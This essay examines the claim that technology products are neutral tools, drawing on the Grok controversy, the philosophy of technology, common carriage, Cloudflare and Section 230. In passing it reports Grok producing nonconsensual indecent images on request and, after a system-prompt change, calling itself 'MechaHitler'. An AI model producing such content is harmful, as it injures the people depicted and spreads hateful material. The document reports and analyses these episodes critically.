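# The neutral tool claim: how technology companies have used it, and whether an AI model can be neutral

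## What a company claims when it calls its product a neutral tool

In January 2026, while people were complaining that the chatbot Grok made indecent pictures on request, a user of the social network X wrote that the complaints were "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". The comparison is a recent example of the neutral tool claim, the argument that a product is neutral and its builder is therefore not responsible for what others do with it. "Builder" here means the company that designs a technology and offers it to others or, for AI, the company that trains the model. Gun makers, telephone companies, search engines and social networks all made some version of the claim before people applied it to chatbots.

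The pen post came from an X user called DogeDesigner, not from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which builds Grok. According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Warns Users Of Grok AI Against Creating Illegal Content*, DogeDesigner added that the person holding the pen decides what gets written and that "Grok works the same way". Musk replied that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X then repeated this, as Fortune (2026) reported. In *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, the AI researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) took this response to imply that Grok is a neutral tool and that all the responsibility falls on its users. But Musk had said only that users would be held responsible for what they make, which could be true even if the company is responsible for something too. Concluding that the company is not responsible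 also requires the pen comparison.

### The argument in two premises

Written out, the claim looks like this:

1. The product is neutral.
2. Whoever supplies something neutral is not answerable for what other people do with it.
3. So the builder is not responsible for what people do with the product.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Salvaggio rejects the premise that the product is neutral, arguing that what Grok produces, unlike what a pen writes, depends on decisions people at xAI made about its training data, standing instructions and output filters.

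One can also grant that a product is perfectly neutral and deny that this settles whether the seller is to blame for its use. Suppose a man at a filling station says he is going to burn down his neighbour's house, and the cashier fills his can anyway. Petrol is about as neutral as a product gets, but hardly anyone would excuse the cashier on that ground, because the cashier's blame depends on what he knew and could have done, not on the nature of petrol.

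Critics can also overreach. Showing that a product is not neutral takes one defence away from its builder, but someone still has to show what the builder did wrong. For example, a cookbook with butter in every recipe is not neutral about butter, but that does not make its writer responsible for a reader's kitchen fire.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" is nearly as loose a word as "neutral". People are causally responsible for an outcome if something they did, or failed to do, helped to bring it about. They are morally responsible if it is fair to hold them to account for it, which also depends on what they controlled and could have foreseen. They are legally responsible if a court or regulator can punish them for it or make them pay. People and companies are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. A careful driver who hits a child running out from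 behind a van has caused an injury without deserving blame for it. An employer may have to pay for damage an employee caused, even if the employer was nowhere near. A company may deserve blame for something that no statute covers.

Suppose a landlord has known for months that the street door of a block of flats does not lock, and a burglar walks in and empties one of the flats. The burglar is entirely to blame for the theft, but that does not reduce the landlord's blame for the door. If the lock had been sound and the burglar had smashed it, the landlord would not be at fault, but this would be because the landlord had looked after the door, not because there was a burglar to blame instead.

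So holding the user responsible doesn't by itself make the builder less responsible. We still have to ask how much the builder contributed and how much it could foresee. The answer will sometimes be "very little", but blaming the user doesn't answer either question.

Compensation, however, is limited to what the tenant lost, and a court may have to decide how much each party pays. Contracts can also divide that responsibility. According to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging*, X's terms of service from 15 January 2026 make users responsible for the AI content they create. Those terms may settle responsibility between X and its users, but a stranger whose photograph a user altered has not agreed to them.

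*How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) draws on studies of the climate debate to argue that talk about individual fault tends to crowd out talk about companies and governments. The paper does not deny that users can be at fault. If its argument is right, blaming users can protect a builder in practice even though it proves nothing about the builder.

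Lawyers treat the supplier's liability as a separate question from the user's. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, a 2026 study of German law, takes as given the guilt of a user who deliberately makes sexual images of children with an AI model. It then considers whether the person behind the model is also criminally liable. That person might be a researcher, a company's legal representative or an independent developer, and the study varies details such as the model's purpose, the server's location and whether the system stores the images.

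### Six things "neutral" can mean

The premise that the product is neutral has at least six readings, and different industries have leaned on different ones.

1. *An object without values.* A hammer is neither good nor bad; only what people do with it is. Philosophers call the general form of this view the value-neutrality thesis, and its best-known popular form is the American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people. The essay *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts it with the view that a society where guns circulate freely is a different kind of society, so that one can reasonably judge the technology too.
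2. *A carrier that does not choose.* A telephone company connects the call whatever the callers mean to say. A service like this is a passive intermediary: it transmits or stores other people's material without choosing or shaping it.
3. *A product with many uses.* A video recorder can make pirate copies, and it can also save a programme for somebody who is out that evening. The builder's point is that it did not make the machine for the piracy.
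4. *An automatic rule.* A search engine orders pages by a formula, and no employee picks the winner.
5. *A source that takes no side.* An encyclopedia might set out a dispute about abortion without favouring either position. This is viewpoint neutrality, and it concerns what the source itself asserts.
6. *A servant that only obeys.* Musk made this claim for Grok when he wrote, as TechRadar reported, that it generates images "only according to user requests".

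A product can be neutral in one sense and not in another. The post office is a neutral carrier when it delivers a partisan newspaper, because it doesn't choose the contents, but the newspaper is still partisan. A formula can rank websites automatically and still push small ones down the page, because somebody decided what it should count. Obeying every request is nearly the opposite of taking no side, since an assistant that writes any campaign leaflet it is asked for helps one side each time.

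Musk's own statement shows how hard it is to stick to one meaning of "neutral tool." He wrote that Grok would do only what users ask, and also that it would refuse to produce anything illegal. Refusing illegal requests is sensible, but it means that Grok does not simply obey its users, and that someone at the company had to decide which requests it would refuse.

The pen is an effective comparison because it is neutral in nearly every sense on the list. A listener who agrees that pens have no opinions can easily end up also accepting that the product does not choose, was not made for harm and adds nothing of its own. For a chatbot, each of those claims needs its own argument. DogeDesigner's post left room for this difference when it said that what you get from Grok "depends a lot" on what you put in, since what you get from a pen depends on that almost completely.

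### Neutrality of aim, of procedure and of effect

Under any of the six meanings, "neutral" can mean either treating each side the same or affecting each side equally. Suppose a village meeting is debating whether to build a bypass, and the chair gives each side five minutes. The people in favour need only say that lorries keep hitting children. The people against lose because they need ten minutes to explain why new roads fill up with new traffic.

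The chair did not want either side to win, which is neutrality of aim. Both sides got the same five minutes, which is neutrality of procedure. But the rule left one side better off, so there was no neutrality of effect. If the chair had picked five minutes to make the opponents lose, the procedure and effect would have been the same, but the aim would not have been neutral. If the chair had instead given the opponents ten minutes so that both cases could get a proper hearing, the aim would have been neutral and the effect closer to neutral, but the procedure would not have been.

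Political philosophers asked what makes a state neutral long before anyone asked the same of software. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten gives the example of legislators who make the majority's religion the official one only because they think people will then respect the government more. They have no view on whether the religion is true and don't intend to favour any faith, but most people would say the state had taken a side. Patten concludes that neutral intentions are not enough, and asks instead whether the policy itself helps or hinders rival ways of life equally. This is a stricter test than applying one rule to everybody.

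Effects are also hard to judge, because "better off" needs a baseline. The bypass's opponents were worse off than if the meeting had run all evening, but perhaps better off than if there had been no meeting. A company that calls its product neutral rarely says which kind of neutrality it means, and the evidence for each is different. Outsiders can sometimes inspect a procedure, and they can measure effects once they have settled on a baseline. They mostly have to take the company's word about its aims, or wait for a lawsuit to bring out its internal documents.

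### Why builders make the claim

The plainest motive for calling a product neutral is to avoid liability. In January 2026 the Indian government warned X that it could lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection a platform has for material its users post, if it failed to act on Grok's images, according to Free Press Journal. In the United States, Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported in November that two Democratic attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies. If the companies designed a feature for making nude images, as alleged, they can hardly maintain that the purpose came from the user alone.

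Regulation gives builders a similar reason to call their products neutral. If a tool is neutral, legislators should presumably punish people who misuse it and leave the product alone. A case in Minnesota shows what a company stands to gain from that. National Memo's *Musk Fighting To Protect AI Apps* (2026) reported that xAI went to federal court to block a state law aimed at apps and websites that make sexual images of people without their consent.

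Customers also disagree about what they want. *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026) examines complaints about Grok that consumers sent to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and takes its title from one customer's demand. Other people, and many governments, want much tighter limits. No setting will please them all, so a company has an obvious interest in denying that the choice is its own.

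A company's claim to be neutral can still be true when its motive is self-interest. Patten points out that the reasons for neutrality are often not neutral themselves: a country might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral in that quarrel. Similarly, a telephone company that connects every call because every call earns money is still neutral about which calls it connects.

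There are also respectable reasons for wanting builders not to restrict how a product is used, such as the freedom of its users. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool". Maitra and colleagues quote this remark to criticise it. But most people would object to a word processor that stopped them typing certain sentences, and it's fair to ask why a more capable writing aid should be so different.

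The other reason is fear of private censorship. When a few companies supply the tools that very many people write with, their refusals give them some power over what gets written, though nobody elected them. Heavy liability could make this worse. In *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, DiResta and Szóka (2026) harshly criticize Musk's handling of Grok, but they warn that if the law punished a company for every unlawful image it failed to block, the company would take down lawful material as well. They also urge care with the word "censorship", which can mean that someone is suppressing speech, that the suppression breaks US constitutional law, or that it violates the values behind free speech. A company that declines to draw a picture is censoring in the first, purely factual sense. It is not breaking the First Amendment, which restrains governments, and whether it is doing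 anything wrong depends on the picture.

These reasons support a builder's promise not to interfere with what people do. They give much less support to the idea that a builder who keeps that promise has no duties to anyone else. The landlord in the earlier example should not search the tenants' visitors, but should still fix the door.

### What a language model is

How much a chatbot resembles a pen depends partly on how companies make it. A language model is a program that a company trains on large amounts of text to produce text. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* explains that it learns to predict the next word from the words before it. With only this training, it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a list. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Grok, is a language model that the company has trained further to answer users. This stage, called post-training,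 uses examples, written rules and ratings of the model's answers to shape how it responds. Salvaggio mentions that OpenAI used conversations in question-and-answer form so that ChatGPT would reply to people and not just continue their text.

Finally, there is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. In July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt instructing it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" as long as it could back them up. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the line, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. The company then ran experiments to find which of its own instructions had caused this. In an account reproduced in Willison (2025), xAI blamed several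 lines, including a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reply "just like a human".

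## Whether an object can contain values

xAI blamed Grok's "MechaHitler" episode on sentences written in plain English in the chatbot's system prompt. Guns and bridges contain no such sentences, and some philosophers conclude that they contain no values either. In their view, calling a bridge racist is only a way of talking about the people who built it. If they are right, one version of the neutral tool claim has a true premise, that objects, at least, are neutral.

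Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, gives the fullest defence of this view, the value-neutrality thesis, in Kroes and Verbeek's essay collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). He defends the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill", though he grants that people rarely kill with their bare hands. In his view, artefacts, the things people make to do a job, do not have values. He accepts that a builder may have strong values and that the product may have terrible effects, but denies that the builder's values pass into the product.

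### Pitt's argument

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Boaz Miller sets the argument out like this:

1. An artefact contains values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt argues that nobody can find values in artefacts. If someone claims that the drawings of a road bridge contain the planner's racism, Pitt asks where it is. You might point to the bridge's height above the road, but that is one of many numbers on the sheet. Why should the height be a value and the depth of the roadbed not? Inspecting the bridge itself doesn't help, since it consists of bricks, stone and so on, and Pitt asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

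Pitt adds that even if values could get into an object, it would be hard to say whose they were. Virginia Tech's football stadium may stand for prestige to the university's president and for a professional career to a player. Managers, designers, manufacturers and marketers also all work on a new product, and Pitt thinks they bring values to every decision they make. With so many values involved, picking out one would be arbitrary. This is what he means by the "trivial sense" in his conclusion. If everything people make is full of values, we learn nothing about a gun by hearing that it is too.

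### Whether a value has to be identifiable

Miller argues that a value can be present even if people can't identify it. He imagines a blind woman who admires great archers and collects their memorabilia, though she could not recognise a good archer if she met one. The archers' excellence is still real. He also thinks that values in technology are often effective because people don't notice them. A council that bans sleeping in the park can expect objections, but if it puts bars on the benches, most people will walk past without thinking about them.

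Sybren Heyndels also rejects Pitt's thesis, but argues in *Technology and Neutrality* (2023) that these examples are unconvincing. The archery enthusiast cannot see the archer, but might well judge the archer by how she talks about the sport or by feeling how steadily she draws the bow. Somebody could also still find a value that most people overlook. To refute Pitt here, Miller would need a value in an object that nobody could identify by any evidence, and he doesn't offer one.

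Heyndels seems right about this, but it helps Pitt less than one might expect. Pitt never says who has to be able to identify the value, or how. If it is enough that a historian could identify it after a month of archival research, nobody has to point to it in the drawing, and the challenge about the bridge is much weaker. The dispute then depends on whether any evidence of the value exists.

### What an artefact is for

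Miller thinks there is. Designers sometimes write their values down. For example, the design documents for a computer game that taught girls to program named autonomy and gender equity. Such a document is evidence about the product but not part of it, whereas Grok's system prompt was both. Miller also argues that a danger sign embodies safety in its shape and reflective surface as well as in its wording. Heyndels replies that a defender of neutrality can accept all this and still hold that the metal and paint are neutral toward the message, even if some materials carry it better than others.

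Heyndels's own objection is that Pitt misunderstands what an artefact is. A physicist would list an object's weight, colour and shape, and that list would include no values, but it would include no purposes either. A physicist could describe every atom of a stopped clock without finding anything wrong with it. To say that the clock isn't working, one has to know what it is for. So a purely physical description leaves out what makes the object a clock. Once Pitt includes functions in the description, he can't exclude values on the ground that they aren't physical properties.

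Functions are an ordinary subject of research in several sciences. Heyndels mentions biologists who study the adaptations of finches, historians who work out why somebody built an object, and anthropologists who find functions nobody intended, such as a totem pole's role in holding a group together.

An object can have a function without embodying a value. In the same book as Pitt, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes illustrate the difference with a knife and a sea dike. A knife is for cutting, and although cutting bread may help to keep someone healthy, health is not part of what the knife is for. A dike is for protecting the people behind it from floods, and one can hardly describe that function without mentioning their safety. Van de Poel and Kroes propose that an artefact embodies a value if somebody designed it for that value and its design could contribute to the value in the right circumstances.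 A well-made dike therefore embodies safety even if a freak tide comes over the top, but a cardboard dike would not, even if it was designed for safety, because it could not hold back a flood.

The same reasoning applies to bad purposes. In *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*, a review of an earlier book by Pitt, Shrader-Frechette (2000) argued that a technology cannot be neutral if its makers designed it for indiscriminate killing and nobody can use it in a way that defeats that purpose. This fits a biological weapon much better than a hunting rifle. But Pitt's thesis is about all artefacts, so one dike or one biological weapon is enough to refute it, even if a knife is neutral.

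The dike example also helps answer Pitt's complaint that too many values go into any product. Hundreds of people may have worked on the dike, some for the wages and others in the hope of promotion, but those motives don't explain its height. Safety does, so it isn't arbitrary to pick out that value. Miller instead argues that values in objects matter because objects last. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people. Doing so now would mean digging much of it up, however much attitudes have changed.

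The part of Pitt's position that survives is mostly a point about the word "contain". Van de Poel and Kroes accept that a dike's value depends on human purposes as well as on earth and stone. Miller compares values in objects with a five-dollar bill, which really is a five-dollar bill, but only because people share the belief that it is. Pitt is right that a bridge contains no values if they would have to be physically present in it. But a critic of a product only needs it to have values in the way that the bill is worth five dollars.

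### Robert Moses's bridges

The bridge in Pitt's challenge comes from a famous story. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had deliberately built the bridges over the parkways to the Long Island beaches too low for buses. According to Winner, Moses did this to make the beaches hard to reach for people without cars, among them many Black New Yorkers. Winner's evidence came from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

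Other scholars have challenged the story. Heyndels reports that Bernward Joerges disputed the evidence from Caro in 1999. In the same year, Woolgar and Cooper published an article whose title listed the bridges among the "urban legends" of their field. Van de Poel and Kroes describe doubts about whether Moses's motives were racist and whether the bridges made it impossible to reach the beaches by public transport.

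The philosophers mostly still use the example. Van de Poel and Kroes say that a planner who did what Winner described is at least conceivable. Heyndels points out that if Pitt's thesis is that artefacts *cannot* embody values, a merely possible counterexample is enough. The logic is fair, but it does little to refute Pitt, who already allows that Moses may have been prejudiced and ordered the bridges accordingly. Pitt answers that the prejudice would still be in Moses. The argument about functions therefore has to settle the dispute, because the story can't, even if it is true.

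The bridges became the standard evidence that builders actually put values into what they build, but they are not evidence of this if the story is false. Miller, who accepts the story for the sake of argument, also uses it to show how long a value can last in an object, since the bridges would go on excluding people after attitudes to race had changed. That example works only if the bridges did exclude people.

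However, the dispute is evidence against Pitt's claim that nobody can identify values empirically. As Heyndels observes, historians find out what a builder intended by checking sources and weighing other explanations. This work is empirical even if, in this case, it shows that Winner was wrong.

### What an object makes easy or hard

The argument so far depends heavily on the designer's intentions. Michael Klenk, another philosopher of technology, objected in 2021 that this makes an object's values hard to discover and impossible to change. Records of designers' intentions get lost, and two factories might make identical rifles for different reasons. People also put old objects to new uses. Heyndels answers that later users' intentions count too, so an object's value can change if most people come to use it for something else. His examples of new uses include dynamite, which by most accounts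 Alfred Nobel did not intend for killing people.

Klenk's own proposal relies on affordances rather than designers' intentions. Affordances are the actions that an object makes possible or easier for someone in a given situation. A chair affords sitting, for instance. On this view, an object embodies a value if we have reason to welcome or oppose its making an action possible. An assault rifle makes killing easy whatever its designer intended, and we have reason to oppose that. But objects have a great many affordances, some of them absurd. Even a spoon could be used to kill someone. Tollon (2022), in *Artifacts and affordances*, finds Klenk's version insufficient and proposes grading affordances by their force, which should help separate weak affordances like the spoon's from strong ones like the rifle's.

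Peter-Paul Verbeek, who co-edited the book containing Pitt's chapter, thinks that a gun also changes the person who holds it. In a passage Miller quotes, he writes that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman and his adversary a potential victim. Miller is sympathetic but wonders how general this is. He carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager, wrote that it was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later. Two men's memories can't settle what guns do to people in general, which would require figures on what happens when more people carry them.

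An object can also change what people do without changing their character. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) discusses the philosopher David Morrow's argument that technology does this by making some actions easier. If a fast train cuts a trip to a Broadway show from nine hours to five, someone who used to settle for the local theatre may start going to New York. Industrial fishing gear makes it easier to catch more fish, and a fishery may then collapse even though no single fisherman did anything wicked.

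The essay objects that a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. He probably does, but his share seems very small compared with the loss of all the fish. Blaming the user works best for a single bad act by one person, and much less well when the damage is the sum of ten thousand ordinary decisions.

### A bench with dividers

Miller offers a test for picking out at least some of the objects that embody values. An artefact embodies a value, he suggests, if it meets three conditions:

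- it has a function that is itself value-laden;
- it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively;
- there is no other reasonable justification for those features.

Some public benches have bars that divide them into single seats. Miller treats such benches as hostile to homeless people, because the bars stop anyone from lying down. Keeping homeless people from sleeping on a bench is a value-laden function, and a long flat bench needs bars, or something like them, to perform it. But the council might say that the bars are armrests for elderly people, who need something to push on when they stand up. That justification is reasonable, so if it is true of a particular bench, that bench fails the test.

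Miller's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the bench could fail it and still embody a value. Miller mentions an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. He thinks the camera may reveal its makers' racist assumptions, but admits that his condition doesn't cover it.

The bench's design and location help test the claim that the bars are armrests. If the bars are an inch high, nobody can push on them to stand up, so they don't work as armrests. If they are at a comfortable height, they could be armrests, but this is less believable if the council put these benches only in the square where people had been sleeping, and none outside the clinic.

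The bench also shows a weakness in the test. Any reasonable justification is enough, even if it wasn't the council's actual reason, so a council that wants to be rid of homeless people can choose the bench with the best excuse. Under van de Poel and Kroes's conditions, the designer's real purpose would matter, so letters and minutes could help settle the question. Those conditions could still mislead, because the manufacturer may have designed the bench to help the elderly, while the council may have chosen it to stop people sleeping in the square.

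On Klenk's account, nobody's motives matter. The bench makes it easier to stand up and harder to sleep. If we have reason to welcome the first effect and oppose the second, the bench embodies a good value and a bad one. This is probably the most accurate description of the bench for someone who wants to lie down on it.

### Whether responsibility depends on it

Pitt suspects that people deny his thesis because they want to blame the machine for what they did themselves. Miller answers that the thesis can also be used to escape blame, as when weapons companies say that they only supply neutral tools. Both temptations are real, but neither the thesis nor its denial is a good excuse. The cashier at the filling station, for example, was to blame even though the petrol was neutral.

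Pitt, the best-known defender of the view that objects have no values, reasons in much the same way. In one of his examples, a child darts in front of a car, the driver slams on the brakes, and they fail. Pitt blames the driver if the driver neglected the maintenance, and whoever installed or inspected the brakes if they were faulty. He also says that the people who design and make a machine are responsible for its working properly.

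The slogan about guns misses this. "People kill" may be true, but the people to blame may include whoever decided to do without a safety catch. (Whether American law allows a victim to sue the gun's maker is another matter.)

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as an architect concerned only with the technical side of buildings. Miller draws on a study of the Nazi death camps by the philosopher Eric Katz, who found that the camps' furnaces had extra chambers to speed up cremation and did not keep different people's ashes separate. Miller argues that if such furnaces were neutral, engineers would have a weaker reason to refuse to build them, because they would have to weigh possible good uses against the bad ones.

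This seems to concede too much to the idea of neutrality. An engineer who knows what the furnaces are for has an overwhelming reason to refuse, whether the furnaces themselves are evil or only the order for them is. Their unusual features still matter because they are evidence of what the builders knew.

Suppose that Pitt is wrong and a pistol does embody something bad. Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, two other contributors to the book, object that on Verbeek's view we ought to send the murderer to prison together with his pistol. Verbeek replies that a thing can help shape what people do without being to blame, and that people can still take responsibility for their actions. Heyndels also reserves blame for human beings, including designers who were culpably ignorant of the harm their product would do.

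## Carrying other people's messages: telegraph, telephone and internet hosts

If two people plan a robbery over the phone, the telephone company can defend itself as a passive intermediary. It has no say in what the callers discuss, so they are responsible for the robbery. This version of the neutral tool claim is about what the company does, so the company doesn't need to know whether a wire can contain values. Outsiders can check the claim by looking at how the company treats its customers, and for telephone companies it is mostly true.

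### The bargain of common carriage

English judges long ago held that innkeepers, ferrymen and others who offered to serve the public had to accept anyone who could pay and charge a reasonable price. Lawyers call a business with this duty a common carrier if it moves goods, people or messages. The US Congress made telegraph and telephone companies common carriers in 1910. A common carrier of messages must serve everyone alike and, in return, is not liable for what the messages say.

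A man rented telephone equipment that played recorded attacks on a bishop to anyone who called. The bishop complained to the telephone company, which left the line connected. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), New York's highest court held that the company had not published the attacks and was not liable for them.

This company is rather like the cashier who sold petrol to a man threatening arson, since both had been told what the customer was doing. But the cashier could have refused, whereas a telephone company mostly has a duty to serve its customers. Most of us would not want it to be free to refuse them, because a company that had to cut off slanderers would need to listen for slander. The telephone company's excuse therefore depends on its duty to serve and its callers' privacy at least as much as on its neutrality. A company without that duty can't use the same excuse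 just because it behaves like a telephone company most of the time.

### Western Union and the election of 1876

Telegraph companies carried messages for decades before Congress required them to. In 1876 Western Union dominated the American telegraph and had an exclusive arrangement with the Associated Press, the agency that supplied much of the country's news. That November's presidential election, between the Republican Rutherford Hayes and the Democrat Samuel Tilden, led to months of dispute over the returns from several states. Democrats accused both companies of working for Hayes, who won, and nicknamed the agency the "Hayesociated Press".

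The evidence that the Associated Press's coverage favoured Hayes is fairly good. William Henry Smith, who ran its western branch, was a friend and political ally of Hayes, and their letters survive. But the Associated Press chose what to write, so it was never a passive intermediary. Western Union was, or should have been, a passive intermediary, and its clearest fault was its exclusive arrangement with the Associated Press, which made it hard for a rival agency to compete.

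Popular histories also repeat a more serious accusation, that Western Union secretly passed Democrats' telegrams to the Republicans during the count. The evidence for this is much weaker, and readers can easily confuse the accusation with two better-documented episodes. In one, the *New York Times* editor John Reid pressed the Republican chairman to tell party leaders in the disputed states not to concede. According to The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876*, Reid took the telegrams to the Western Union office and charged them to the newspaper's account. Reid was acting as a partisan, but he was a customer of Western Union, and a neutral carrier would also have sent the telegrams.

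In the other episode, someone leaked telegrams from Western Union's files to the press. According to American Heritage, the telegrams showed that Democrats had tried to bribe the boards that certified the votes. The leak hurt the Democrats, but it came a few years after the election, and by then Congress had obtained many of the company's telegrams by subpoena. American Heritage also reports that a House committee investigated the election in 1878 and found nothing of substance against Hayes, though that finding does not clear the telegraph company.

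The 1876 election is some evidence that a carrier can favour one side without altering any messages, by giving one customer terms that others can't get, but it is poor evidence that a carrier stole an election.

### Cloudflare's three exceptions

Cloudflare, an American infrastructure company, protects websites from attackers who try to knock them offline by flooding them with traffic. No law makes it serve everyone, but it has argued that companies like it should be neutral about content. In a post on 31 August 2022, its chief executive Matthew Prince and his colleague Alissa Starzak compared its security services to a telephone line, which the telephone company doesn't cut off if a customer says something racist.

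Cloudflare had already made two exceptions. In August 2017 it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, days after a man drove into a crowd and killed a woman at a far-right rally in Charlottesville. Prince told employees that he had woken up "in a bad mood" and decided to throw the site off the internet. He also argued publicly that nobody should have that power. In August 2019 the company dropped 8chan, a message board where a gunman had apparently posted his manifesto before killing more than twenty people in El Paso.

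Prince and Starzak gave a good reason to regret these decisions. They wrote that after each one, the number of authoritarian governments asking Cloudflare to drop human rights groups rose, and that these governments often quoted the company's own justifications. But three days after that post, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment campaigns, because it believed lives were in immediate danger.

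With three exceptions among millions of websites, Cloudflare is still much closer to neutrality than any social network. But a telephone company can tell an angry caller that it isn't allowed to cut somebody off, while Cloudflare can only say that it would rather not. People have known since 2017 that it can, so leaving a notorious site online is also a decision that the company has to defend. It may have a good defence, such as the danger to human rights groups, but that would justify its policy without showing that it had no choice.

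### How American law came to Section 230

Online services that store messages for anyone to read raised a harder problem than telephone calls. CompuServe gave its subscribers access to Rumorville, a newsletter written by an outside firm, without reviewing it first. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over what Rumorville had published about it, and a federal court in New York ruled on the case in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). The court compared CompuServe to a library or bookshop, which is liable for a libellous book only if it knows, or has reason to know, what the book contains. It ruled for CompuServe because the company neither knew nor had reason to know what was in Rumorville.

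Prodigy, another online service, did more to control what users posted. It advertised itself as suitable for families, screened messages for offensive words and appointed people to look after its boards. In 1994 an anonymous user wrote on one of the boards that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, had committed fraud. (The firm's founders later pleaded guilty to fraud, though over other dealings.) In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court held that because Prodigy controlled what appeared on its boards, it was a publisher like a newspaper and could be liable even for a message it had never noticed.

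The two cases gave companies a reason not to check messages, because a company that removed some bad ones risked becoming liable for all those it missed, while a company that removed none was fairly safe. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 largely in response to the Prodigy decision (Cernavskis, 2025, *Immunizing the Algorithm Only as Much as It Needs*). It also wanted to stop lawsuits from ruining a young industry.

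The law has two main provisions. The first, (c)(1), bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The second, (c)(2), protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable, whether or not such material is constitutionally protected". *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (Holmes, 2023) says that companies rely on the first far more often, partly because many courts have read it to cover removing material as well as leaving it up.

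A defendant has to meet three conditions to win under (c)(1). First, it must provide or use an "interactive computer service", a term that courts have read broadly enough to include Craigslist, Zoom, Google's search engine and broadband providers. Second, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. Third, somebody else must have provided the information. Courts sometimes judge this third condition with the neutral tools test, in which they consider whether a website merely offered a feature or materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

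The law did not make clear what happens when a service knows about a harmful message and leaves it up. A court settled the question in Kenneth Zeran's case. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, somebody posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the dead. Whoever posted them told readers to call Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements. He received many abusive calls, including death threats. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but more advertisements appeared, and he sued the company for reacting too slowly.

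In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL from liability even after Zeran's complaints. The judges reasoned that if a complaint created liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. This is a serious argument, since few companies would pay to investigate a stranger's post when they could delete it for free. But the ruling left Zeran with no one to sue, because he couldn't find out who had posted the advertisements. Other courts followed the decision, and it still shapes American law on the subject.

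After *Zeran*, AOL had roughly the same protection from liability for other people's messages as a telephone company, but no duty to carry them, so it could remove any message or customer it disliked.

### The law does not require neutrality

Neither provision requires a platform to be neutral, and (c)(2) would make little sense if either did, because deciding what is "objectionable" is bound to involve somebody's values. Congress was trying to help companies like Prodigy, which had lost its protection by moderating. Many people, including some legislators, still believe that a platform loses this protection if it isn't neutral. At a US Senate hearing in 2018, Senator Ted Cruz told Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg that the protection depended on being a "neutral public forum".

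In 2019 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have required large companies to prove to a regulator that they moderated without political bias before they could have the protection. The bill, which didn't pass, would have been pointless if the law already required neutrality. The worry behind it is reasonable, because a few companies have great power over what people read. But a broad duty of neutrality would bring back something like the Prodigy problem. For example, a forum for people recovering from anorexia would be useless to its members if it had to treat every opinion about starving oneself alike.

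### What the word "platform" did

*The Politics of 'Platforms'* (2010), by the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, offers an explanation for why companies talked so much about neutrality if the law never required it. The paper examines how YouTube and its owner, Google, described the service. A platform can be a computer system that others build on, a raised surface to stand on, or a place to speak from. Gillespie argued that this range of meanings let YouTube use the same word to make different promises to different people.

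To users, YouTube's word "platform" suggested a stage open to everybody, where an amateur could find an audience without a television company's permission. To advertisers, it suggested a place to launch a brand next to videos that would not embarrass it. YouTube told lawmakers that a platform merely held up other people's material, so the company deserved protection from liability for it. These promises conflict because YouTube has to favor some videos over others to keep advertisers happy, and then it isn't neutral. A more specific word, such as "broadcaster" or "warehouse", would have made the conflict easier to notice.

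In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), Gillespie went further and argued that all platforms moderate, even those that claim to be open to everything, and that moderation is central to what a platform offers. This seems right. Even 8chan prohibited posting content that was illegal in the United States, and an email service that delivered all spam would soon lose its users. Moderating doesn't make a company the author of what remains, but it does make "we don't choose" false as a general description of a social network.

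### Europe protects the passive host

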